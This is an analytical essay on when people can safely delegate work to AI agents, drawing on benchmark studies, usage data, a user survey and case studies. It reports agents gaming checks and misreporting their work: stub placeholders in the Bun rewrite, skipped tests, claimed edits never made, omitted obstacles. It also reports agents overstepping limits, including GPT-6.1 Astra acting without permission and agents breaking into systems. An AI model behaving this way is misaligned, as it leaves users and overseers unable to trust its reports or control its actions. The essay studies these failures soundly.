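The most accurate agent had an average score of 0.85. Suppose it always solved some tasks, never solved others and had an even chance on the rest. A score of 0.85 would then mean that about 19 tasks in 100 were uncertain. Half of these would fail in any one run, which would account for nine or ten of the agent's 20 failures per 100 tasks. The other ten or eleven would be systematic. If the uncertain tasks succeed more often than they fail, the systematic share is larger. This is only an illustration, but it suggests that rerunning tasks would leave at least half of this agent's failures in place.

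Mehta (2026), in *Consistency Amplifies*, ran three models five times on each of ten programming tasks. The models that were more consistent in the number of steps they took also succeeded more often. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's step count varied by 15% between runs, and it succeeded in 58% of them. GPT-5's step count varied by 32% and Llama 3.1 70B's by 47%, and they succeeded in 32% and 4% of their runs, respectively.

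But Claude's consistency did not always help. In 71% of its failures, it made the same wrong assumption about the task in all five runs. Claude failed 21 of its 50 runs, so 71% is about 15 failures, which matches three tasks with five runs each. The percentage is therefore very uncertain, but even three such tasks show that an agent can be consistently wrong. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) also notes that an agent would be perfectly consistent but useless if it failed every task in the same way.

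A company might ask an agent to delete the records of inactive customers, meaning those who haven't bought anything. If the agent takes "inactive" to mean customers who haven't logged in, it will delete the wrong records however many times it runs. Each run might also pass a check the agent wrote, since the check would use the same definition.

A user who discovers this mistake can define the word in the instructions or handle such requests themselves, but random failures have no pattern for users to learn.

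An agent's mistakes can be hard to discover. Someone who runs the agent five times and gets the same answer will probably trust it more, and this is usually reasonable. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta had four models answer 200 questions ten times each. When a model took no more than two different paths across its runs of a question, it was right 82% to 87% of the time, compared with 41% to 65% when it took four or more. Variation between runs predicted failure with an AUC of 0.62 to 0.78.

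This is partly because easy questions lead to both consistent behaviour and correct answers. But *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* reports that even among the easy questions, consistent runs were more accurate by 16.5 percentage points for Gemini and 6.8 for GPT-5. There was almost no difference for Claude, which got over 90% of the easy questions right either way. So disagreement between runs is a useful warning, though it requires running the agent several times. Agreement is weaker evidence, since 13% to 18% of the consistent answers were still wrong.

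Random failures may also have fixable causes. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) finds that agents that operate a computer get better results with clearer instructions but can still behave inconsistently. The researchers suspect that an agent picks a different plan each time and that some plans are more fragile than others. If so, saving a plan that worked could make the next run more reliable, but it could also turn a random failure into a systematic one if the saved plan is bad.

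### Longer tasks and the average error rate

Agents may be limited largely by how often they fail on long tasks. METR measures this with a time horizon, the length of task an agent completes half the time, where length is how long a skilled person would need. As Kaddour and colleagues note, METR found that the length of tasks agents could complete doubled about every seven months over six years. METR's later figures show faster growth since 2024.

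For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR evaluated in March 2026, the horizon was at least 16 hours at 50% success but only about three hours at 80%. This gap can look like a sign of unpredictable failure, but any agent that does worse on longer tasks will have one. METR assumes that the odds of success fall smoothly as tasks get longer. With 16 and three hours as the two points, and *t* as the length of the task in hours, the curve is approximately

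odds of success = (16/*t*)<sup>0.83</sup>

At three hours the odds are 4 to 1, or 80%. Shorter tasks are safer:

| Success rate needed | Longest task on this curve |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours |
| 90% | 68 minutes |
| 95.2% | 26 minutes |
| 99% | 4 minutes |

So a user whose stakes match the 100-task example should delegate only tasks that would take a person 26 minutes or less, even if the model's horizon is 16 hours. This requires an estimate of that time, but no knowledge of the model's particular weaknesses. People can often judge how long a task would take fairly well, as the developers in METR's trial did.

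If the whole curve shifts so that the horizon doubles to 32 hours, the 26 minutes also doubles, to 52. The lower error rate at each task length lets users delegate longer tasks, even though failures are no easier to predict. This is the best argument that the average error rate matters.

But task length doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. If the agent had the same chance of failing in each hour of work, a 50% horizon of 16 hours would imply an 80% horizon of about five hours, whereas METR's figure is three. One possible reason is that some kinds of task are much riskier than others of the same length, so the agent fails some short tasks but succeeds on some very long ones. If users could recognize the risky kinds, they could delegate many tasks longer than 26 minutes.

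These numbers are uncertain because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and because the table extrapolates a curve from only two points to success rates that are hard to measure. Most of METR's tasks also involve software and have results that a computer can score, so a 26-minute limit might not apply to writing a contract or planning a trip.

### Asking the agent before it starts

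An agent could help the user more directly by forecasting whether it will succeed. Kaddour and colleagues tested this on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which on average require changes to 107 lines of code across four files. One agent did the work, and a second agent running the same model estimated the chance of success before, during and after the run. Before the run, the second agent could read the code but not change or execute it.

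| | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast after the run | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUC before the run | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUC after the run | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUC after the run, when asked to find bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

All three models greatly overestimated the chance of success. Before the run, Gemini's forecasts averaged 99%, so they could hardly differ between hard and easy tasks.

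The forecasts separated successes from failures slightly better before the run than after it, when the second agent could see the finished code. Plausible code may distract from the difficulty of the task. In one case, an agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the run, the forecast was a 45% chance of success, because the agent might not know the exact name of an internal setting. After seeing the code, the second agent raised the forecast to 82%, but the code failed. However, the confidence intervals are wide (0.50 to 0.75 for GPT-5.2 Codex before the run), so the difference between the earlier and later forecasts may be due to chance.

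An AUC of 0.62 is too low for choosing which high-stakes tasks to delegate. If the confidence scores for successes and failures follow two bell curves of equal width, and 35% of all tasks succeed, then even the 10% of tasks with the highest scores would succeed only about 53% of the time. A user who needs a 95% success rate could not delegate even that group.

Forecasts made during the run were no better as warnings. Confidence fell as the work progressed in 71% of GPT-5.2 Codex's runs and 97% of Claude's, but it fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed. A user who stopped every run in which confidence fell would also stop runs that would have succeeded.

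Telling the second agent to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence. Among failed tasks, the share with a forecast of at least 70% fell from 72% to 45%. For GPT-5.2 Codex, the instruction only lowered all the forecasts by about the same amount, so rescaling them with a formula would have worked better. For Gemini and Claude, the forecasts fell more on failed tasks than on successful ones, which suggests that the search found some real problems, although these differences could be due to chance. The search raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52 per task.

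Asking several models to predict the outcome doesn't necessarily help either. Before the run, all three agreed on whether the agent would succeed or fail on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. The models appear to have been optimistic for similar reasons, so their agreement added little information.

The problem also appears in data science. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), a supervising agent estimated how often a new analysis of the same data, with slightly different but reasonable choices, would give a more positive answer. Its estimates had a rank correlation with the actual frequencies of 0.34 when the data contained a real effect and 0.18 when they did not, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. The estimates were therefore worse when there was no real effect, which is when a user most needs to know that a conclusion is unstable.

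A model may contain more information about its chances of success than its stated confidence reflects, as the earlier experiments with hidden answer probabilities suggested. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) tried to predict success from the numbers inside the model as it worked. On tasks involving command lines, databases and Python code, this worked better than judging from the model's output. The study used small models whose internals anyone can inspect. Users can't inspect the internals of the leading commercial models, so the companies would have to provide warnings of likely failure.

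### Matching tasks with abilities

A user could compare the task with what the system has done before, instead of asking the agent. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* makes this comparison using 18 scales that rate a task's demands. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning or understanding other people's beliefs, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the task is and how much work it involves. Each scale starts at 0, for no demand, and the most demanding tasks are rated 5 or above.

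The researchers first had a language model rate the demands of 16,108 questions from 63 kinds of task, according to written rules. This produced nearly 290,000 ratings. They then tested 15 language models on the questions to find out how much of each demand a model can handle.

Suppose a model has ability levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a new task has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the task needs level 4 on the second scale and the model has only level 2. The user learns this, and the reason for it, before delegating.

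The forecasts come from a small statistical program that the researchers train on the ratings and the model's past results. The program also accounts for how easy the answer is to guess, since a weak model can get a multiple-choice question right by chance. It predicts success on individual questions better than programs that learn directly from the text, especially on new tasks and benchmarks. Such forecasts would be most useful in these cases, because users already have a record to go by when they have seen many similar tasks.

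Doing better than other forecasting programs doesn't make the method good enough for high stakes. The researchers point out that earlier programs usually do poorly on unfamiliar tasks, so they are not very hard to beat. The study also tested language models on separate questions, while an agent's success depends on its tools, its plan and what it finds along the way. The scale for the amount of work accounts for some of this. Ten simple additions need no more mathematical ability than one, but a model that gets each right 97% of the time will get all ten right only 74% of the time. The scale would not account for unexpected changes in what the agent finds, such as a web page that has changed since yesterday.

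Each new model must be tested on the questions to get its own profile. The researchers found that a small sample gives similar results, so this need not be a serious obstacle. The task ratings stay the same, and a firm could use them to see which additional jobs a new version can do.

Morris and colleagues propose a simpler tool, the jaggedness profile, which is a chart of how far a model is above or below people in each skill. The jaggedness index alone is little use for delegation, because two models can have the same index and opposite weaknesses. With the profile, users can at least see which skills to be careful with.

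Even so, the profile gives only an average for each skill. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 out of 15 in competition mathematics and 41% on visual puzzles. Someone who saw these scores would delegate the mathematics and keep the puzzles, which is much better than treating both alike. But about one in eight of the mathematics answers would still be wrong, and the profile wouldn't show which ones.

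A more detailed profile could help, but it would also be harder to use. Morris and colleagues consider profiles with 10 to 20 broad mental abilities, which are easy to survey but hard to connect with a real task. Practical skills such as writing or coding are easier to understand, but one European list of occupational skills has about 14,000 entries. Morris and colleagues also suggest that a model could use its own profile to refuse a task it is bad at and recommend another model, so the user would not have to read the profile.

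Morris and colleagues propose comparing each profile with the strengths and weaknesses that users perceive. If the two differ, either users have the wrong idea of the model or the benchmarks don't represent what people use it for. They have not tested whether profiles improve delegation, and they acknowledge that the information might confuse people. In the earlier classification experiment, descriptions of an AI system's behaviour helped people in one task but not in another, so a profile would probably need testing with its intended users.

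## What people and firms hand over to agents in practice

Hardly anyone has test results showing where their agent is weak, yet many people let agents work without approving each step. Usage data from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, suggest that people who keep using it approve fewer of its actions in advance. If unpredictable failure strongly limited delegation, users should grow more cautious as they see more failures.

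### Automatic approval and interruptions

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve every action. Users can switch to automatic approval and interrupt the agent if they see a problem. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions used it in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

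The two can rise together because interruptions partly replace approvals. Suppose Claude takes 20 actions in a turn and one of them is wrong. A new user who approves each action can refuse the wrong one before it happens, without interrupting Claude. An experienced user lets Claude run, then interrupts when they notice the mistake.

Anthropic takes the extra interruptions as a sign that experienced users are still watching. That is plausible, but these users may also be giving Claude harder tasks, which need more input. Users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and because they already had enough help to continue alone in 7%. As The Decoder points out, experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. They leave about 91% of turns uninterrupted, and the interruption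 rate doesn't show how many mistakes they miss.

The increase in automatic approval may also reflect which users stayed. The data cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and the study came out five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions averaged about five a day. People who found the agent's failures intolerable probably left long before their 750th session. Some of those who stayed may have wanted automatic approval from the start and taken a while to change the default.

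Anthropic is studying its own product, and it uses the findings to argue against rules that would require people to approve every action. Users' growing trust in an agent also doesn't prove that the trust is justified. In METR's first trial, AI slowed developers down, but they still believed afterward that it had saved them time. Agents' reliability has also improved less than their accuracy by Princeton's measures.

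### Whether users hold agents back

Anthropic argues that users give agents less autonomy than the models could handle, and calls this gap a "deployment overhang". Half of all Claude Code turns last less than about 45 seconds. Only the longest turns have grown much, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. By comparison, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours.

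Anthropic acknowledges that the two figures are not directly comparable, because METR measures how long a person would need to do the task and Anthropic measures how long Claude runs. METR's figure is also for a 50% success rate, so short turns may be a sensible response to the average error rate.

The longest turns lengthened smoothly across model releases, which is better evidence for an overhang. If the models' ability were the only limit, turns should lengthen abruptly when a new model comes out. The smooth growth suggests that users were also learning to trust the agent, or that the product was improving in other ways. After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suspects that this was partly because the number of users doubled by mid-February and partly because people returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work.

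Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This is consistent with people delegating more as errors become rarer, even if they can't predict the remaining errors any better. However, Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and the staff may have become better at instructing it.

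These figures don't show whether users delegate selectively. Anthropic could find out by comparing how often experienced users turn on automatic approval for different kinds of task. They have learned something about the frontier if they use it on tasks where Claude rarely fails and check each step on the others, but they have only become more trusting if they use it equally often on both.

### What users do after a failure

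*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) examines delegation failures, defined as cases where an agent carries out a task in a way the user did not expect or want. The definition excludes cases where the agent wasn't able to do the task. The researchers collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities, and used a language model to find descriptions of these failures. Most of the researchers work at Microsoft, which sells AI agents.

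The search found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. Mittal and colleagues sorted them into 23 categories and seven groups:

| Group | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wasting time or stopping too early | 29.0% | Keeps running without making progress |
| Ignoring instructions or plans | 26.8% | Departs from a plan the user approved |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Reports an edit that it never made |
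| Misjudging its authority | 15.7% | Takes a consequential action without asking |
| Poor social conduct | 6.8% | Gives a wrong answer with great confidence |
| Exposing information | 2.5% | Reveals the names of other customers |
| Passing a check without doing the job | 1.9% | Skips the failing tests it was supposed to fix |

These shares don't show how often agents fail, because people post about experiences they find remarkable, and the communities lean towards programming. The researchers therefore also surveyed 73 frequent agent users in July and August 2026. Each read short scenarios for five of the 23 categories, said whether they had experienced each kind of failure, and rated how serious and how noticeable it would be.

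Participants tended to consider the more serious failures harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61 across the 23 categories). They gave bypassing a security control an average severity of 4.24 out of 5, compared with 2.35 for stopping too early. Users can easily see that an agent has stopped, but the result may look normal if the agent disabled a safeguard to finish the job.

This makes it harder to learn from experience, since users see mostly the harmless failures. Users also forget many failures. When Mittal and colleagues asked participants to recall a failure before showing them any scenarios, 36 of the 73 described a specific one, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 categories. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apologies, although 13 of the 16 people who later read about this behaviour said they had experienced it. Failures that nobody noticed are missing from the survey,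 so serious ones may be more common than its results suggest.

Participants who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious than did those who only considered it plausible. They were also more willing to delegate again, by 0.87 points on a five-point scale. Perhaps living through a failure shows people that they can deal with it. But the survey recruited only people who still use agents, so it left out anyone who had stopped using them because of a failure. Participants who had experienced a failure may also have had milder failures in mind.

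Most of the participants' longer-term remedies changed how they delegated. The most common, at 36%, was to give the agent better instructions. People tended to restrict an agent's permissions after it exceeded its authority, and to check its output by hand after it misreported its work. One participant discarded everything an agent had changed and redid the fix alone. That person now reviews every change instead of relying on the agent's summary, but is still somewhat likely to delegate to it again.

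So these users respond to unpredictable failures mainly by adding limits and checks, which can use up much of the time that delegation saves. Mittal and colleagues paraphrase one Reddit user who had to watch an agent so closely that the work took several times longer than doing it alone.

### Half a million lines in 11 days

Good automatic checks can free people from supervising each step closely. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. He wanted to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors that kept crashing Bun. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that agents translated all 535,496 lines in 11 days in May, for about $165,000 at list prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year, and says that Bun would never have spared them for it.

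Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at the same time. One agent translated a file, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code, so the first agent's reasoning could not sway them.

Reviewers running the same model can miss the same mistakes, but Bun also had an independent check in its test suite, which runs the program and compares the results with the correct ones. The suite contains about 60,000 tests that make over a million comparisons. The tests are written in TypeScript, which Bun runs, so they could check the Rust version without being translated. Sumner did not skip or delete any tests, and merged the new code only once they all passed on every platform.

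The agents wrote the first version of Bun's Rust rewrite in about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, but none of it worked yet. Most of the remaining time went into fixing some 16,000 compiler errors and then the failing tests. The first full run on Bun's test servers had 972 failing test files, and two days later the number was down to 23.

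Some of the agents' behaviour was hard to foresee. When Sumner told them to get the code to compile, they replaced functions that caused errors with empty placeholders. The placeholders compiled but would fail any test that needed the functions to work. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours. Agents also interfered with each other's unsaved changes until he banned the commands that caused this.

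With the tests, Sumner didn't need to know in advance which of Bun's 1,448 Zig files the agents would get wrong. Neither predictability nor a low error rate would have been enough for this job. If the agents' mistakes were independent, a 95.2% chance of a flawless translation would have required an error rate of at most about one file in 30,000.

The tests missed some mistakes. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that worked before the translation but not after it, and says the team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, Zig always runs code inside a certain kind of internal check, while Rust removes both the check and the code inside it from the version that users get. As a result, a feature that reloads web pages during development sometimes broke for users, even though it worked in the team's own builds.

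Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an unreleased Anthropic model, so someone else might have chosen a less flattering example. He also supervised the agents for most of the 11 days, and as Bun's creator he was unusually able to spot problems. Still, Claude Code has run on the Rust version of Bun since June.

Checking took Sumner little effort because Bun's developers had already written 60,000 tests for other reasons. Few jobs come with so many existing tests. A company developing a new product would have to decide what the right results are and then write its own tests. For the strategy case at BCG, the only way to check GPT-4's recommendation was to repeat much of the analysis.

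### The release that OpenAI cancelled

Tests help less when an agent reaches the right result by unacceptable means. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short in "staying within scope and authorisation" and in how it told users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests, the model did not accurately disclose its actions.

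Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was less likely than its predecessor to give up before a task was complete. But it was also more likely to continue without permission, sometimes using outside tools when this could be unsafe. Jain said it was difficult to make an agent push through obstacles and still stay within its limits.

Unpredictable failure seems to have limited delegation here, because a user can't safely hand over a task without knowing whether the agent will respect its limits. But the press reports give no failure rates, so the reason for OpenAI's decision may have been that the model overstepped too often on average, rather than unpredictably. The reports also cite deception, which is a separate reason not to release a model, and an agent that misreports its actions weakens the main check most users have.

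OpenAI was also under outside pressure. Its agents had broken into other organizations' systems during the summer, and Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop the company from training new models without independent oversight, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. OpenAI might have been more willing to accept the same test results a year earlier.

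OpenAI planned to find the cause, reward the right behaviour in training and keep the same base model for later versions. The delay was short, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) adds that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models after security incidents, had recently resumed it, and had cut off the models' internet access.

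OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the GPT-6.2 models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. A user who reads that a job is finished may therefore not learn what the agent failed to solve.

OpenAI also suggests that developers instruct GPT-6.2 Astra to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and keep working, but to check with the user before doing anything irreversible (Search Engine Journal, *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*). If the model follows these instructions and recognizes which actions are irreversible, the user doesn't have to predict every mistake, because the ones it makes on its own can be undone.

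### Unpredictability and the cost of checking

Bun suggests that the effort of checking often limits delegation. *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a working paper by Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu described in a Straits Times column, sorts tasks by whether they are easy to automate and whether the results are easy to verify. The economists put tasks that are easy to automate but hard to verify in the "runaway risk zone". The column gives the example of a structural calculation that looks fine until the building collapses in a storm.

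When people can't easily judge AI's work, delegating too much is as much a danger as delegating too little. AI can produce plausible work faster than people can check it, and if buyers can't tell good work from bad, bad work may fill the market, as sometimes happens with used cars. Reviews and trusted brands help buyers judge a supplier's average quality, but not whether a particular calculation is right.

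Verification cost is not entirely separate from unpredictability, because a user who knew which outputs were wrong would not need to check any. Suppose an agent fails on a share *p* of tasks, a success gains 1, a failure loses *L*, and a perfect check costs *k*. A user who knew exactly which tasks would fail would delegate the others and earn 1 − *p* per task on average. Without that knowledge, the user can keep everything and earn 0, delegate without checking and earn (1 − *p*) − *pL*, or check everything and earn (1 − *p*) − *k*. The loss from unpredictability is therefore

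min(1 − *p*, *pL*, *k*)

The user's loss from unpredictability is the smallest of three amounts: the gains forgone by not delegating, the losses from undetected errors, and the cost of checking. For the earlier agent, with a 10% error rate and a loss of 20 per error, the first two are 0.9 and 2. If a check costs 0.01, the user loses only 0.01 per task to unpredictability.

Usage data fit this explanation but don't prove it. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the 998,481 actions that Anthropic sampled from agents its customers had built, and no other field accounts for more than a few per cent. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to test, while checking work in law, medicine or finance may take a lot of effort. But programmers are also best able to set up agents, and current models are especially good at code. Counting actions also exaggerates software's share, because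 a programming job can involve many small edits.

Anthropic also found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. If fear of unpredictable failure determined how closely people supervise agents, they should supervise complex tasks more closely. They may supervise them less because approving each of several hundred steps is impractical, though Anthropic thinks complex tasks may also come from more experienced users. Claude estimated both the complexity and the human involvement, and it sometimes recorded involvement where there was none.

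A firm could test whether people hold back from delegating because checking takes effort or because they can't predict where the agent will fail. In one department, it could make checking easier without telling users anything new about where the agent fails. If delegation rises, the effort of checking was holding it back. In another department, the firm could tell users which kinds of task the agent gets wrong and leave the checks as they are. A rise there would point to unpredictability.

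### Rare large losses

Some firms may accept frequent small mistakes but not a tiny chance of a disaster. The shelved OpenAI model shows why the number of errors can be misleading. Suppose a firm gains 1 for each task an agent completes, loses 1 for each task it leaves unfinished, and loses 50 each time it oversteps its authority. Over 100 tasks, an older agent completes 89, leaves 10 unfinished and oversteps once, for a total of 89 − 10 − 50 = +29. A newer agent completes 93, leaves four unfinished and oversteps three times, for a total of 93 − 4 − 150 = −61. The firm would lose money by using the newer agent, even though its error rate is 7% instead of 11%.

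Warnings may not solve this problem. If a success gains 1 and a failure loses 10,000, delegation is worthwhile only when the chance of failure is below about one in 10,000. Suppose an agent fails on 1% of tasks and a warning system flags nine in ten of those. The agent still fails on about one in 1,000 of the tasks that aren't flagged, which is ten times the break-even rate.

People seem to keep agents away from dangerous actions. In Anthropic's sample, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, though this doesn't prove that people are avoiding riskier tasks, because most everyday work is low-risk and reversible. Agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, took 80% of the actions. In the survey by Mittal and colleagues, bypassing security was the failure that most discouraged people from delegating again, though only five of the 17 people who rated it had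 experienced it.

Liability is another plausible reason to withhold work from agents, though neither the usage data nor the user survey measures its effect. The Straits Times mentions that in big projects it helps to be able to sue someone with enough money to pay damages. A firm that hires an engineering company can often recover some of its loss if a calculation is wrong, but it may have no such claim against the supplier of an AI model. A lawyer or doctor who signs off on an agent's work may also be personally responsible for it.

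If liability is the obstacle, firms should delegate more when an insurer or supplier agrees to cover losses, even if the agent fails as often and as unpredictably as before. Firms that use the same agent for the same work should also delegate different amounts under different contracts. A firm that fears the failures themselves, for example because they would harm patients, should respond much less to an agreement to cover losses.

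### Integration and ability

A firm may also delegate little because it has not yet connected the agent to its systems or written down what the agent needs to know. Anthropic reports that 12% of the times Claude stopped on its own in Claude Code, it did so to ask for missing passwords or access. Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude before the agents wrote any code, and his server still ran out of disk space and crashed several times. Developers may also have to revise their instructions when a new model replaces the old one.

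Most of the work of integrating an agent comes at the start, so firms are likely to delegate tasks they do thousands of times first, and to delegate much more once the agent is connected. That would happen even if nobody could predict the agent's failures. If employees still keep suitable tasks for themselves after the agent is connected, integration can't be the main reason. A 2025 survey of practitioners by Pan and colleagues, cited by Anthropic, found that agents in regular use tend to be simple and supervised by people. These agents are already running, so the supervision suggests that something besides integration limits how much firms delegate.

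The simplest explanation is that agents are still not good enough at many jobs, such as long ones or ones that need everyday visual judgment. Mittal and colleagues left out failures caused by a lack of ability, so they can't say how much this matters. Anthropic's usage data include only tasks people chose to give an agent.

A firm could test this explanation by giving an agent a random sample of the tasks its employees keep, without acting on the results. If the agent fails at most of them, its lack of ability is enough to explain why employees keep them. If it succeeds at most of them, employees are withholding work that it could do. The firm could then ask the employees to predict which tasks the agent got right. If they can't, unpredictability may be the reason they withhold the work. If they predict well and still keep the tasks, the firm should look at liability, integration or the employees'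 own incentives.
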